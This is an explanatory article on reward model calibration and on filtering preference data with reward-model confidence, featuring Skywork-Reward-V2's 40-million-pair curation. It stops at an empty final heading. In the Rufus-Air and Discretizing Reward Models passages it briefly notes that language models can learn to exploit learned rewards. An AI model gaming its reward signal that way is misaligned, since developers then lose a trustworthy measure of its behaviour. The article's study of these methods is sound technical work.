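# Reward model calibration and its use for filtering training data

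## What a reward model's confidence is and what calibration means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, higher for better responses. Developers of language models train reward models on many human or AI judgments because most of what people want from an answer, such as helpfulness, tact and a sensible length, has no formula. The difference between two responses' scores gives a probability that one is better than the other. Developers use that probability to decide which training examples to keep, correct or discard.

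Filtering training data by a reward model's confidence makes sense only if that confidence tracks how often the model is right. A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the response it favors is actually better. For example, among all the comparisons to which it assigns 80%, the favored response should be better 80% of the time. Calibration is hard to check because it requires knowing which response is actually better.

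### From preference pairs to a probability

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another language model. Some annotators also record how strong the preference is, for example on a scale from one to five, but according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers most commonly keep only which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected". A pair that the annotator found nearly even then looks the same in training as one where the choice was obvious.

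The most common kind of reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden positive strength s, and that a judge comparing A with B picks A with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, s = e^r, gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

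The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The margin m is the difference between the two scores. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.95. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the higher-scoring response, so it never falls below 0.5. The margin is also the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p = σ(m). *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) uses this form of the same model.

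To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, attach a small layer that produces one number from its final internal state, and adjust the weights to minimize the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.13 for a pair with a margin of 2 in the right direction and 2.13 for the same margin in the wrong direction. If a fraction q of annotators prefer A and the model gives A the probability p, the average loss over annotators is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, the probability for A should therefore approach its vote share, the fraction of people who prefer A to B.

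Real training sets do not guarantee this. When each pair has only one label, the model can keep lowering its loss on a correctly ordered pair by increasing the margin. If it can order nearly all its training pairs correctly, the loss does little to limit the margins, and they can grow larger than new pairs would justify, which is one way a model becomes overconfident. Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

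Only differences between scores carry meaning. Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair leaves the probability unchanged, and since every training comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 7 on one prompt may be no better than a response that scores −3 on another. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model so that higher scores must mark better responses only "for a fixed prompt". A rule that discards every response below some fixed score, whatever the prompt, thus relies on comparisons between prompts, which were not part of the training. Multiplying the scores does change the probability. Doubling every score keeps the responses in the same order but raises a confidence of 0.73 to 0.88.

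Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model and instead applies the same loss to the language model itself. A response's score is the scaled logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the model before training. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, therefore describe DPO models as implicit reward models. A margin and a confidence can be calculated from these scores in the same way as from a separate reward model's scores.

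### Where developers use reward models in late 2026

Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model generates responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one component of post-training, the further training a language model gets after learning from large amounts of text. Much of the rest uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, explains that every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning had a programmatic check, so its developers did not need "a separate reward model whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

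*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, trains against a reward model only in its last stage. The earlier stages, for mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use, take their rewards from programs and from language models acting as judges. The last stage uses the openly available Skywork-Reward-V2 to make final responses concise, helpful and harmless. The developers put this stage last because a language model can learn to exploit a learned reward, and a late stage gives it less time to do so.

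Best-of-n is a simpler method in which a language model generates n responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) calls it a widely used approach and notes that a language model can also do the scoring. A reward model is faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), which covers models that make a decision in one or a few passes, gives a latency of 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialized models and half a second to five seconds for a language model that writes out its answer.

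The same efficiency makes it practical to score whole datasets. Before choosing prompts for its last stage, the Rufus-Air team ran the Skywork model over the chosen and rejected responses in three public preference datasets. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for producing post-training data, has a "RewardGate" that passes or fails generated samples, including pairs meant for DPO, based on a judge's scores. It sends many of the failures back for a targeted rewrite.

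Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a model whose margins are all twice as large as they should be picks the same responses as a model whose margins are right. But a rule that keeps every pair above a confidence of 0.8 depends on the confidence value itself.

### Measuring calibration

Nobody can check calibration on a single prediction, since a single prediction is either right or wrong. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, borrow an illustration from a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues on neural networks: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The standard measure extends this idea to a whole test set. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence (LeVine and colleagues use ten of equal width), takes the gap between mean confidence and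 accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N the number in all. A prediction counts as accurate when the response with the higher score is the one the label marks as preferred.

Consider an invented test set of 1,000 pairs that fall into three bins.

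| Pairs | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.021 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.661 | | 0.069 |

The ECE is 0.069 and the overall accuracy is 66.1%. The reward model is overconfident in every bin, and the gap is largest where its confidence is highest. For comparison, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports ECE values from 0.05 to 0.27 for three models on one benchmark.

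Suppose that a developer applies a confidence filter, a rule that keeps or discards data according to a reward model's confidence, and keeps only the upper two bins. The reward model agrees with the label on 453 of the remaining 600 pairs, or 75.5%. These pairs are more reliable than the unfiltered set, but the filter also discards 208 pairs that the model had right, along with 192 that it had wrong. A developer who took the confidences at face value would have expected 85% accuracy in the filtered set, 9.5 points more than the actual figure.

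If an evaluator using preference data treats the probability that the model gives to the labeled winner as the model's confidence, every prediction above 0.5 is correct by construction and every prediction below it is wrong, so the accuracy in each bin carries no information. LeVine and colleagues instead use the larger of the two probabilities. Shen and colleagues enter each pair twice, once in each order, and reverse the label to match. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, does the same. Shen and colleagues note that both methods give the same overall ECE.

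A low ECE can also hide errors that cancel out. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with weather forecasts in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance on two equally common kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated. A reward model could similarly have a confidence of 0.8 on both coding questions and requests for advice, be right 90% of the time on the code and 70% on the advice, and show no calibration error on an even mixture of the two. That result would not hold if the model were used to filter a dataset made up only of advice, where it would be overconfident.

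The phrase "reward calibration" has other meanings. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for replacing a score with its approximate quantile among a reference model's responses to the same prompt. Leng and colleagues use it for correcting the rewards that lead a language model to overstate its confidence in its own answers.

### Calibration and the ability to rank errors

Filtering requires low confidence to fall mainly on the wrong predictions, which calibration does not ensure. Suppose a reward model with the same 66.1% accuracy as in the example assigned a confidence of 0.661 to every pair. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for filtering because every pair would have the same value. The three-bin model has a worse ECE but is far more useful because its accuracy varies between bins, from 52% to 83%.

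Shen and colleagues separated accuracy from calibration in real reward models by training them on four public preference datasets with a random portion of the labels reversed. With 30% of the labels reversed, 13 of 16 combinations of base model and dataset still reached at least 90% of their peak accuracy. The probabilities changed much more, bunching around 0.5 as the noise increased. This happens because random reversal moves the fraction of labels favoring each response toward 0.5 without changing the order of the pairs or which response has the majority. If a fraction q of the original labels for some kind of pair favor A, reversing 30% at random changes that fraction to 0.3 + 0.4q, so a unanimous pair drops from 1 to 0.7 and a 60% pair drops to 0.54. On one dataset, the noise improved calibration, lowering the ECE from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model had been overconfident and the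 noise reduced its confidence.

Temperature scaling makes the same correction without corrupting any data. The developer divides every margin by a single positive number T, the temperature, so the probability becomes σ(m / T), and chooses T to minimize the loss on labeled pairs held out of training. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence. In the three-bin example, the best temperature is about 1.8, assuming every pair has its bin's mean confidence. The mean confidences fall from 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 to about 0.53, 0.65 and 0.84, and the ECE falls from 0.069 to roughly 0.015. Accuracy stays at 66.1% because dividing by a positive number never changes which response has the higher score. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on records of real conversations, uses a related method called Platt scaling, which computes σ(a × m + b) and fits both a and b. Setting b to zero and a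 to 1 / T gives temperature scaling, which keeps a tied pair at 0.5.

Temperature scaling can change which pairs a filter keeps if the filter uses a fixed threshold. A rule that keeps the most confident 60% of pairs selects the same pairs before and after scaling, while a rule that keeps pairs above 0.9 would keep the top bin before scaling and lose all of it afterwards. Scaling is therefore worth doing when the threshold is meant to be read as a probability, for instance when a developer wants to limit the share of bad labels in the remaining data. It cannot separate a reward model's confident mistakes from its correct judgments if both have the same scores. A single temperature also cannot correct a model that is overconfident about advice and underconfident about code, and a temperature fitted to one kind of data may be wrong for another.

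Thies and colleagues computed the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must pick the best of four responses, and found that better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The relationship was strong but imperfect, so a high leaderboard rank does not establish that a model is well calibrated.

### What the confidence is a probability of

So far "right" has meant "in agreement with the label", and labels come from different sources. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the correct confidence in A depends on what the label records.

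| The label records | Correct confidence in A |
|---|---|
| The vote of one randomly chosen person | 0.600 |
| The majority of three randomly chosen people | 0.648 |
| The majority of five randomly chosen people | 0.683 |
| The majority of the whole population | 1 |

The middle values come from adding the probabilities of each way A can win. In a vote of three, all three people choose A with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so A wins with probability 0.648. Larger panels match the population's majority more reliably, so this probability approaches 1 as the panel grows, even though the share of people who prefer A stays at 60%.

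A reward model that returns 0.60 for 60/40 pairs like this one is perfectly calibrated to single votes. Tested against the majority votes of five-person panels, the same model looks eight points underconfident, and against the majority of the whole population it looks 40 points underconfident. Training on majority labels, which reduce several votes to the most common one, makes a model overconfident about single votes instead. With large enough panels, the loss pushes its confidence on a 60/40 pair toward 1, which is right for the next majority label but 40 points too high for the next person's vote. An ECE figure means little unless its author also reports how many people voted on each label.

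The choice of target also limits how confident a reward model should be. Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73% between annotators judging responses to general instructions. If two randomly chosen annotators agree on 73% of pairs, a predictor that does not know who is voting can match a single vote at most about 84% of the time. A reward model with an average confidence of 0.95 on such votes would be overconfident, however well it judges the responses. The same average confidence might be reasonable if the target were majority labels.

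None of these targets is necessarily the same as factual correctness. If 60% of people prefer a response that contains a well-worded mistake, a model calibrated to votes should give it 0.60, while a model calibrated to facts should give it something close to 0. Developers who want the probability that a response is correct usually train for it directly. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect, without needing comparisons between responses. An ordinary reward model may still track correctness fairly well when annotators recognize and prefer correct answers. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't guarantee this, so how often it happens has to be measured.

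Some researchers want a reward model's probabilities to match how annotators' opinions are split. Thies and colleagues argue that calibrated probabilities are desirable for models meant to serve people with differing values, because such models should distinguish consensus from contested questions. They cite Halpern and colleagues (2025), who train a set of reward functions so that their combined prediction matches the distribution of annotators' votes. Under this approach, the model should predict 0.60 for a response that 60% of annotators prefer, and pushing the prediction toward 1 would be an error.

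### Disagreement among people and lack of data

A reward model's confidence in a pair of responses can be near 0.5 for two reasons. People may disagree about which response is better, in which case more labels will only confirm the disagreement. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may have seen too few similar examples to tell which response is better, though nearly everyone would agree. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty because it comes from a lack of knowledge.

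*RewardUQ* describes how the Bradley-Terry model separates two kinds of uncertainty. The model treats the true scores as fixed and each label as random, with probabilities given by σ of the true margin. Disagreement among people is therefore modeled entirely as randomness in the labels, while uncertainty about the scores comes from limited data. A single reward model gives only one estimate of the margin, so its confidence mixes the two kinds of uncertainty and cannot be used to separate them.

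The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of several reward models separately, for example from different random starting points, and use their disagreement to measure what the data leave undetermined. Suppose an ensemble's average probability for A is 0.60 on each of two pairs. On the first pair, every member returns 0.60. On the second, half the members return 0.95 and half return 0.25. A yes-or-no label with probability 0.60 has variance 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, which is the sum of the variance between the members' probabilities and the average label variance those probabilities imply. For the first pair, these terms are 0 and 0.24, so all the uncertainty comes from the votes. For the second, they are each about 0.12, so half the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the members, which more labels could in principle remove.

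The separation is unreliable when the ensemble's members share a mistake, because their agreement can then be mistaken for knowledge. This can happen when they are trained on the same data from the same base model. The estimate also depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that the true scores are fixed. Some researchers drop this assumption and have the reward model predict a mean and a variance for each score. *RewardUQ* shows that this flattens the sigmoid and pulls the probabilities toward 0.5 as the variance grows.

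Even a perfect estimate of the vote share does not show whether annotators are indifferent or divided. A 50/50 split can arise because annotators have little preference between two similar responses, or because half firmly want a blunt answer and half firmly want a gentle one. Both produce a margin of zero, but only the second is a dispute that matters for a model's values. A confidence filter treats both cases the same as a pair on which the reward model lacked data.

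## The case for filtering data by confidence

Developers filter preference data with a reward model because public preference datasets contain many labels that look wrong, and they believe a wrong label does more harm than a missing pair. People can't read tens of millions of pairs to find the errors, but a trained reward model can score them all.

### Noisy labels and what they cost

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public DPO datasets with FsfairX, an open reward model. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the response labeled as preferred scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on the fifth, a set of coding pairs, perhaps because faults such as syntax errors are easier to spot. A mismatch does not prove the label is wrong, since the reward model also makes mistakes and some pairs contain nearly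 identical responses.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they read pairs by hand. In some pairs, the user had asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. Training on more of this data did not help. They trained a reward model on each of dozens of public datasets, and the best averaged 69.4 over seven benchmarks. A model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9.

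A rough calculation shows why developers will give up some good data to remove bad labels. Suppose that random errors reverse a fraction e of the labels. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so the average margin in favor of the better response is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The information in the labels scales with the square of that factor, so when the choices are fairly close, N noisy labels are about as informative as N(1 − 2e)² clean ones. At an error rate of 25%, 1,000 pairs are about as informative as 250 clean pairs. Now suppose a filter removes 350 pairs, 185 with wrong labels and 165 with right ones. The remaining 650 have an error rate of 10% and are about as informative as 416 clean pairs. That is about two-thirds more than before filtering, although nearly half of the removed pairs had correct labels. This assumes that the correctly labeled pairs the filter removed were no more informative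 than the ones it kept.

The training loss increases the harm done by label errors. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to the labeled winner. The slope of the loss −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −(1 − p), so its magnitude is 0.95 for a pair at p = 0.05, which is 19 times the 0.05 for a pair at p = 0.95. The DPO loss has the same factor. Late in training, the pairs whose labels contradict the model therefore have the most influence. Removing them is well worthwhile if most of their labels are wrong, but if most are right, the filter discards what the model still has to learn.

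Human annotators cannot check every pair in a very large dataset. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Each label took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At 3,000 labels a week, 40 million pairs would take more than 250 years to label and cost $4 million to $28 million. In a budgeting example, the team assumes 50 cents for a human label and one cent for models to check a pair automatically.

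### Rules for using the score

Now let p come from the reward model that does the filtering, so p = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The model's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. The table applies five rules to four invented pairs.

| Rule | p = 0.95 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.45 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard if confidence is below 0.8 | keep | discard | discard | keep |
| Discard if p is below 0.8 | keep | discard | discard | discard |
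| Discard if model and label disagree | keep | keep | discard | discard |
| Flip the label if model and label disagree | keep | keep | flip | flip |
| Weight the pair by p | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A threshold on confidence alone keeps the pair at p = 0.05, even though the model is 95% confident that the label is wrong. Developers can avoid this by applying the threshold to p instead, or by taking the labels from the scores so that labels and scores cannot conflict.

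In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them by their scores from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and kept only the prompts where each response scored at least 0.5 above the next, which left 2,279 of 3,854. Haldar and colleagues call these rankings high-confidence, but under the Bradley-Terry formula a margin of 0.5 is a confidence of only 0.62. The median gap between the best and worst responses to a prompt was 17.9, which the formula converts to a probability within one ten-millionth of 1. No group of people agrees that reliably, so this model's margins need rescaling before they can be read as probabilities.

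Other projects set the threshold differently. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a minimum margin, then takes the four pairs with the widest margins for each instruction, using no response more than twice. A baseline in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) computes margins with the DPO model being trained, not a separate reward model, and removes the 5% or 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. If the margin is the chosen score minus the rejected score, as is usual in DPO, this rule removes the pairs whose preference labels the model's scores most strongly contradict before it removes any near ties. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion, because a gap in overall score may only be the sum of many small differences. It reports that discarding 90%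 of pairs hurt performance.

Discarding a pair because the model and the label disagree uses only the sign of the margin. Flipping the label instead keeps the pair but relies on the model being right. By the calculation above, flipped pairs are worth 64% as much as clean ones if 90% of the new labels are right, but only 4% as much if 60% are right.

Weighting keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by p or another function of the model's confidence. In one variant, the developer trains on both orders of the pair, giving the original label a weight of p and the reversed label a weight of 1 − p. This pushes the margin of a near tie toward zero and almost flips the label of a pair with p = 0.05. Weighting depends heavily on calibration because every value of p affects training, whereas discarding or flipping pairs when the model disagrees with the label requires only that the model get the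 order right.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to imitate example responses, needs a different rule because each prompt has only one response. The developer scores that response and keeps it if it clears a cutoff. The toolkit *CuratorKIT* uses a language model to rate each response on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, then averages the ratings. Its example configuration sets the cutoff at 0.7. For preference pairs, the chosen response must clear the cutoff and the rejected one must fall below it. A pair scoring 0.71 and 0.69 therefore passes, while a pair scoring 0.95 and 0.72 fails, even though its scores are more than ten times as far apart.

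Developers can also combine rules. To build a dataset called UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues kept only pairs whose prompts a language model had rated good or excellent and harder than "very easy". FsfairX also had to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one, and the chosen response's score had to be above the 25th percentile for its source dataset (the 80th for the coding set). The first version had 170,000 pairs. Models trained on it did worse at coding and following instructions than models trained on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. The researchers attributed this to the loss of information-seeking and reasoning prompts, so they added 20,000 pairs, some under looser rules. The final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and all eight language models they tested had higher average scores when trained on it. They conclude that a reward filter is insufficient by itself.

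### How Skywork-Reward-V2 filtered 40 million pairs

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI applied these ideas to a pool of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs. The team used the filtered data and the standard Bradley-Terry loss to train Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The filtering had two stages, and the first served mainly to build reward models good enough to run the second.

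Stage 1 covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models first described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a user would want, and how to judge the specific case. Annotators corrected these descriptions and then chose the better response. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, but they could not let a language model make the choice. Their labels formed a "gold" set. Language models labeled a larger "silver" set, which the team used to train reward models. The checkpoint most accurate on the gold set became the "best" reward model.

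In each round, the team used the reward model's errors to decide what to label next. For each gold pair, they retrieved k similar unlabeled pairs, where

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5.

The brackets mean rounding up. A gold pair that the model got wrong led the team to add eight new pairs, one at p = 0.55 led to four, and one at p = 0.95 led to one. Low confidence led to more labeling of similar pairs, whereas a confidence filter would have discarded such pairs. The language models labeled the new pairs using a prompt with up to eight similar gold examples and their human verdicts. The team had each model answer several times, took its most common answer, and then merged the answers across models.

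Stage 2 covered the rest of the pool without any further human labeling. It used two checks:

- **Check against the best reward model.** If p was above 0.5, the pair stayed in without relabeling. Otherwise, language models judged it again with the help of similar gold examples.
- **Check against a gold reward model.** The team trained a separate reward model on human-verified pairs only. A pair stayed in if its original label agreed with this gold model and also with either the best reward model or the language-model judges. About 5 million pairs passed in this way without new labels.

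Liu and colleagues describe the first check as keeping pairs on which the model's confidence exceeds 0.5. This confidence is p, the probability of the labeled winner, so a pair passes whenever the model scores that response higher, even if p is only 0.51. The check therefore tests whether the model agrees with the label, not how confident it is. Overconfidence of the kind that temperature scaling corrects does not affect the result. The success of Skywork-Reward-V2 is thus evidence for using a good reward model to catch wrong labels, but it is little evidence about whether to discard pairs with small margins.

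The two stages kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million, or 35% of the total. The team trained seven of the eight reward models only on the 26 million. For the eighth, an experimental version, the team also flipped labels in the discarded pairs and added those pairs back.

### Where the gains came from

The 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. The experimental version with flipped pairs reached 88.6. On a benchmark that pairs a correct answer in a plain style with a wrong one in a more attractive style, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the correct answer 86.5% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter model 54.0%.

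Better reward models also produced better language models. A Llama 3.1 model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 34.4 with the team's previous 27-billion-parameter one. This comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the filter, because the two reward models also differ in base model and amount of training data.

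To separate the effects of quantity and quality, the team tested an early version of the pool with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, whereas adding filtered pairs kept raising the score. Training on 290,000 of the curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, was enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model.

The team also repeated the Stage 1 rounds without human guidance. They kept every pair to which the best reward model gave a p above 0.5, and had language models judge the rest without gold examples. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the data accumulated up to each round.

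| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, plus flipped pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

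By round 8, automatic filtering scored 2 points higher than no filtering, and filtering with human guidance scored almost 7 points higher. Flipping labels added another 4 points when people guided the process, but without guidance it lowered the score in seven of nine measurements. An automatic filter is limited by the accuracy of its models, and flipping is especially sensitive to their errors because each error creates a new wrong label.

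A closer test of a single round showed the same pattern. Filtering with language models alone added 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say may be due to chance, while human curation added 2.3. Giving the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points compared with having them label without examples.

Human annotators helped most when they used tools to check the responses carefully. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, which is less than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the batches of data used in this test. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had the generated descriptions and guidelines, and to 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models.

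The weak result for language models alone may not hold for newer models. The judges in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much stronger models have since been released. The team also could not afford to run the best reasoning models of the time on the whole pool. A single judge combining all the language models from their annotation work averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, slightly above their standard 8-billion-parameter reward model. It beat even the experimental model on two benchmarks of factual and technical correctness, but did worse than that model on the other five.

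### Human checks of kept and flipped pairs

Benchmark scores show that the filtered data trained better reward models, but not whether the filter removed the right pairs. To test this, Liu and colleagues drew random samples of pairs that the filter had kept or flipped and asked people which response was better. They repeated the test with their older reward models as the filter.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agree with kept label | People agree with flipped label |
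|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from Stage 1 | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold reward models together | 86% | 92% |

The older models were among the leading open reward models in 2024, yet flipping the labels they contradicted would have been little better than chance. Requiring both to agree did not help, probably because they made many of the same errors. The gold model did far better even by itself, although it had trained on far fewer pairs than the filter later checked. At least for this pool, the answer to the question raised by the training loss is that labels were usually wrong when the two new reward models contradicted them.

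If these rates held for all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million discarded ones, the original labels would match human judgment only about 59% of the time. By the earlier calculation, a pair from a pool this noisy is worth about 3% of a clean one, which fits the finding that 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no gain. The filter still lets errors through, since people rejected the label on about one in seven kept pairs.

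Liu and colleagues do not give the sample sizes or say who the judges were. If the judges came from the same team of annotators or followed the same guidelines, the test favors the gold model, which was trained on those annotators' decisions. High agreement would then show that the filter reproduces this team's standards across millions of pairs, but not that other people share those standards.

### Preferences the protocol may miss

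Those standards leave out some preferences by design. Liu and colleagues had their annotators judge each pair by set criteria, whereas most projects ask people for their own preference. They say that this makes labels more consistent but "may not fully capture minority preferences". They also put objective and uncontroversial pairs first in the queue and discarded pairs when an annotator could not tell which response was better.

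Most of the pool suits filtering by confidence. Language models classified about 75% of the pairs as objective, and rated 74% as low in controversy, 20% as medium and 6% as high. A single correct label is harder to establish for the subjective pairs. When the team relabeled gold pairs to test their methods, people working without language-model tools matched the original label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The full method, with human guidance and similar gold examples, matched it on 93% and 84%, respectively.

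One reason Liu and colleagues avoided conflicting labels is that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting. They call this finding under-studied and left it out of their main results. They also write that not all the discarded pairs were wrong or useless, and that a single reward model may be unable to represent people with different preferences. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for pairs with a checkable right answer.

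### What leading developers disclose

Skywork's account is unusually detailed. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed public documents about OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. He found that developers mostly explain how they use preference data in training but say little about how they filter it, and that newer documents contain less information than older ones.

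The filters that developers have disclosed most clearly rely on annotators' judgments rather than a reward model. In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic used only comparisons in which the annotator expressed more than the weakest available preference. The same year, OpenAI dropped ties from the training data for its InstructGPT reward model. For Llama 2, Meta asked annotators how strongly they preferred the response they chose and changed the loss to require wider margins for stronger preferences. This resembles weighting by confidence, except that the confidence came from people. For Llama 3, Meta removed pairs with similar responses before training its reward model.

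Two disclosures come closer to filtering with a model's scores. For Qwen 2, Alibaba had a reward model pick the most and least preferred of several sampled responses, then paired them for DPO. This selects the widest margin available for each prompt, so any error in the reward model's ranking becomes an error in the label. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions classifiers built from language models that select high-quality prompts and responses, but Chalkidis considers the description vague.

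There appears to be no public information about how preference data was filtered for Gemini, Gemma, or GPT-4 and its successors. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google and OpenAI use confidence thresholds or which pairs such thresholds remove. The detailed evidence comes from open projects such as Skywork-Reward-V2 and UltraMix, whose reward models are mostly much smaller than the language models that leading companies sell.

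## The case that confidence fails when it matters

Sceptics of confidence filtering can accept that a good reward model finds many wrong labels in a pool like Skywork's. They object that the model's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs and among the very highest scores, and that a developer who filters with it may throw away the evidence of the model's mistakes.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

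A reward model can be highly confident without any relevant data, because a single margin cannot separate disagreement among annotators from a lack of data. Suppose a reward model's final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of two features, and its 1,000 training pairs each differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. The training loss has no effect on the second weight, which keeps its starting value, say 0.5. If a new pair differs only in the second feature, by six units, the margin is 3 and the confidence is 0.95, although no training label is relevant to the choice. A difference of 12 units gives 0.998, so the model becomes more confident as the pair becomes less like the training data.

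One of the methods that *RewardUQ* compares would detect this problem. It gives each score a standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z lists the response's features and H is a matrix that grows in the directions in which the training pairs differ. With a standard normal prior on each weight, applying the formula to the feature differences in the example gives a standard deviation of 0.03 for a pair like the training pairs and 6 for the new pair. A margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 6 doesn't establish which response is better. Real reward models also adjust the features during training, so the standard deviations of familiar and new pairs are less clearly separated, but an ordinary margin still doesn't show this uncertainty.

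Margins can also be wide when the responses are equally good. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. An early Skywork reward model gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles that year. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 18 means near certainty that Djokovic is the better answer. The model also scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, slightly above Farah. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that such gaps are more than noise, because a language model trained on the scores can learn to exploit them.

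Low confidence is just as ambiguous. In the model of *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log odds of a label are the true reward gap multiplied by the annotator's attention, and the labels reveal only the product. A gap of 3 judged with an attention of 0.2 produces the same margin, 0.6, as a gap of 0.6 judged with full attention. Both pairs get a confidence of 0.65, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would discard them, although a careful reader would find the first one easy. If annotators skim long technical answers, the filter will tend to remove those answers.

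### Selecting the highest score

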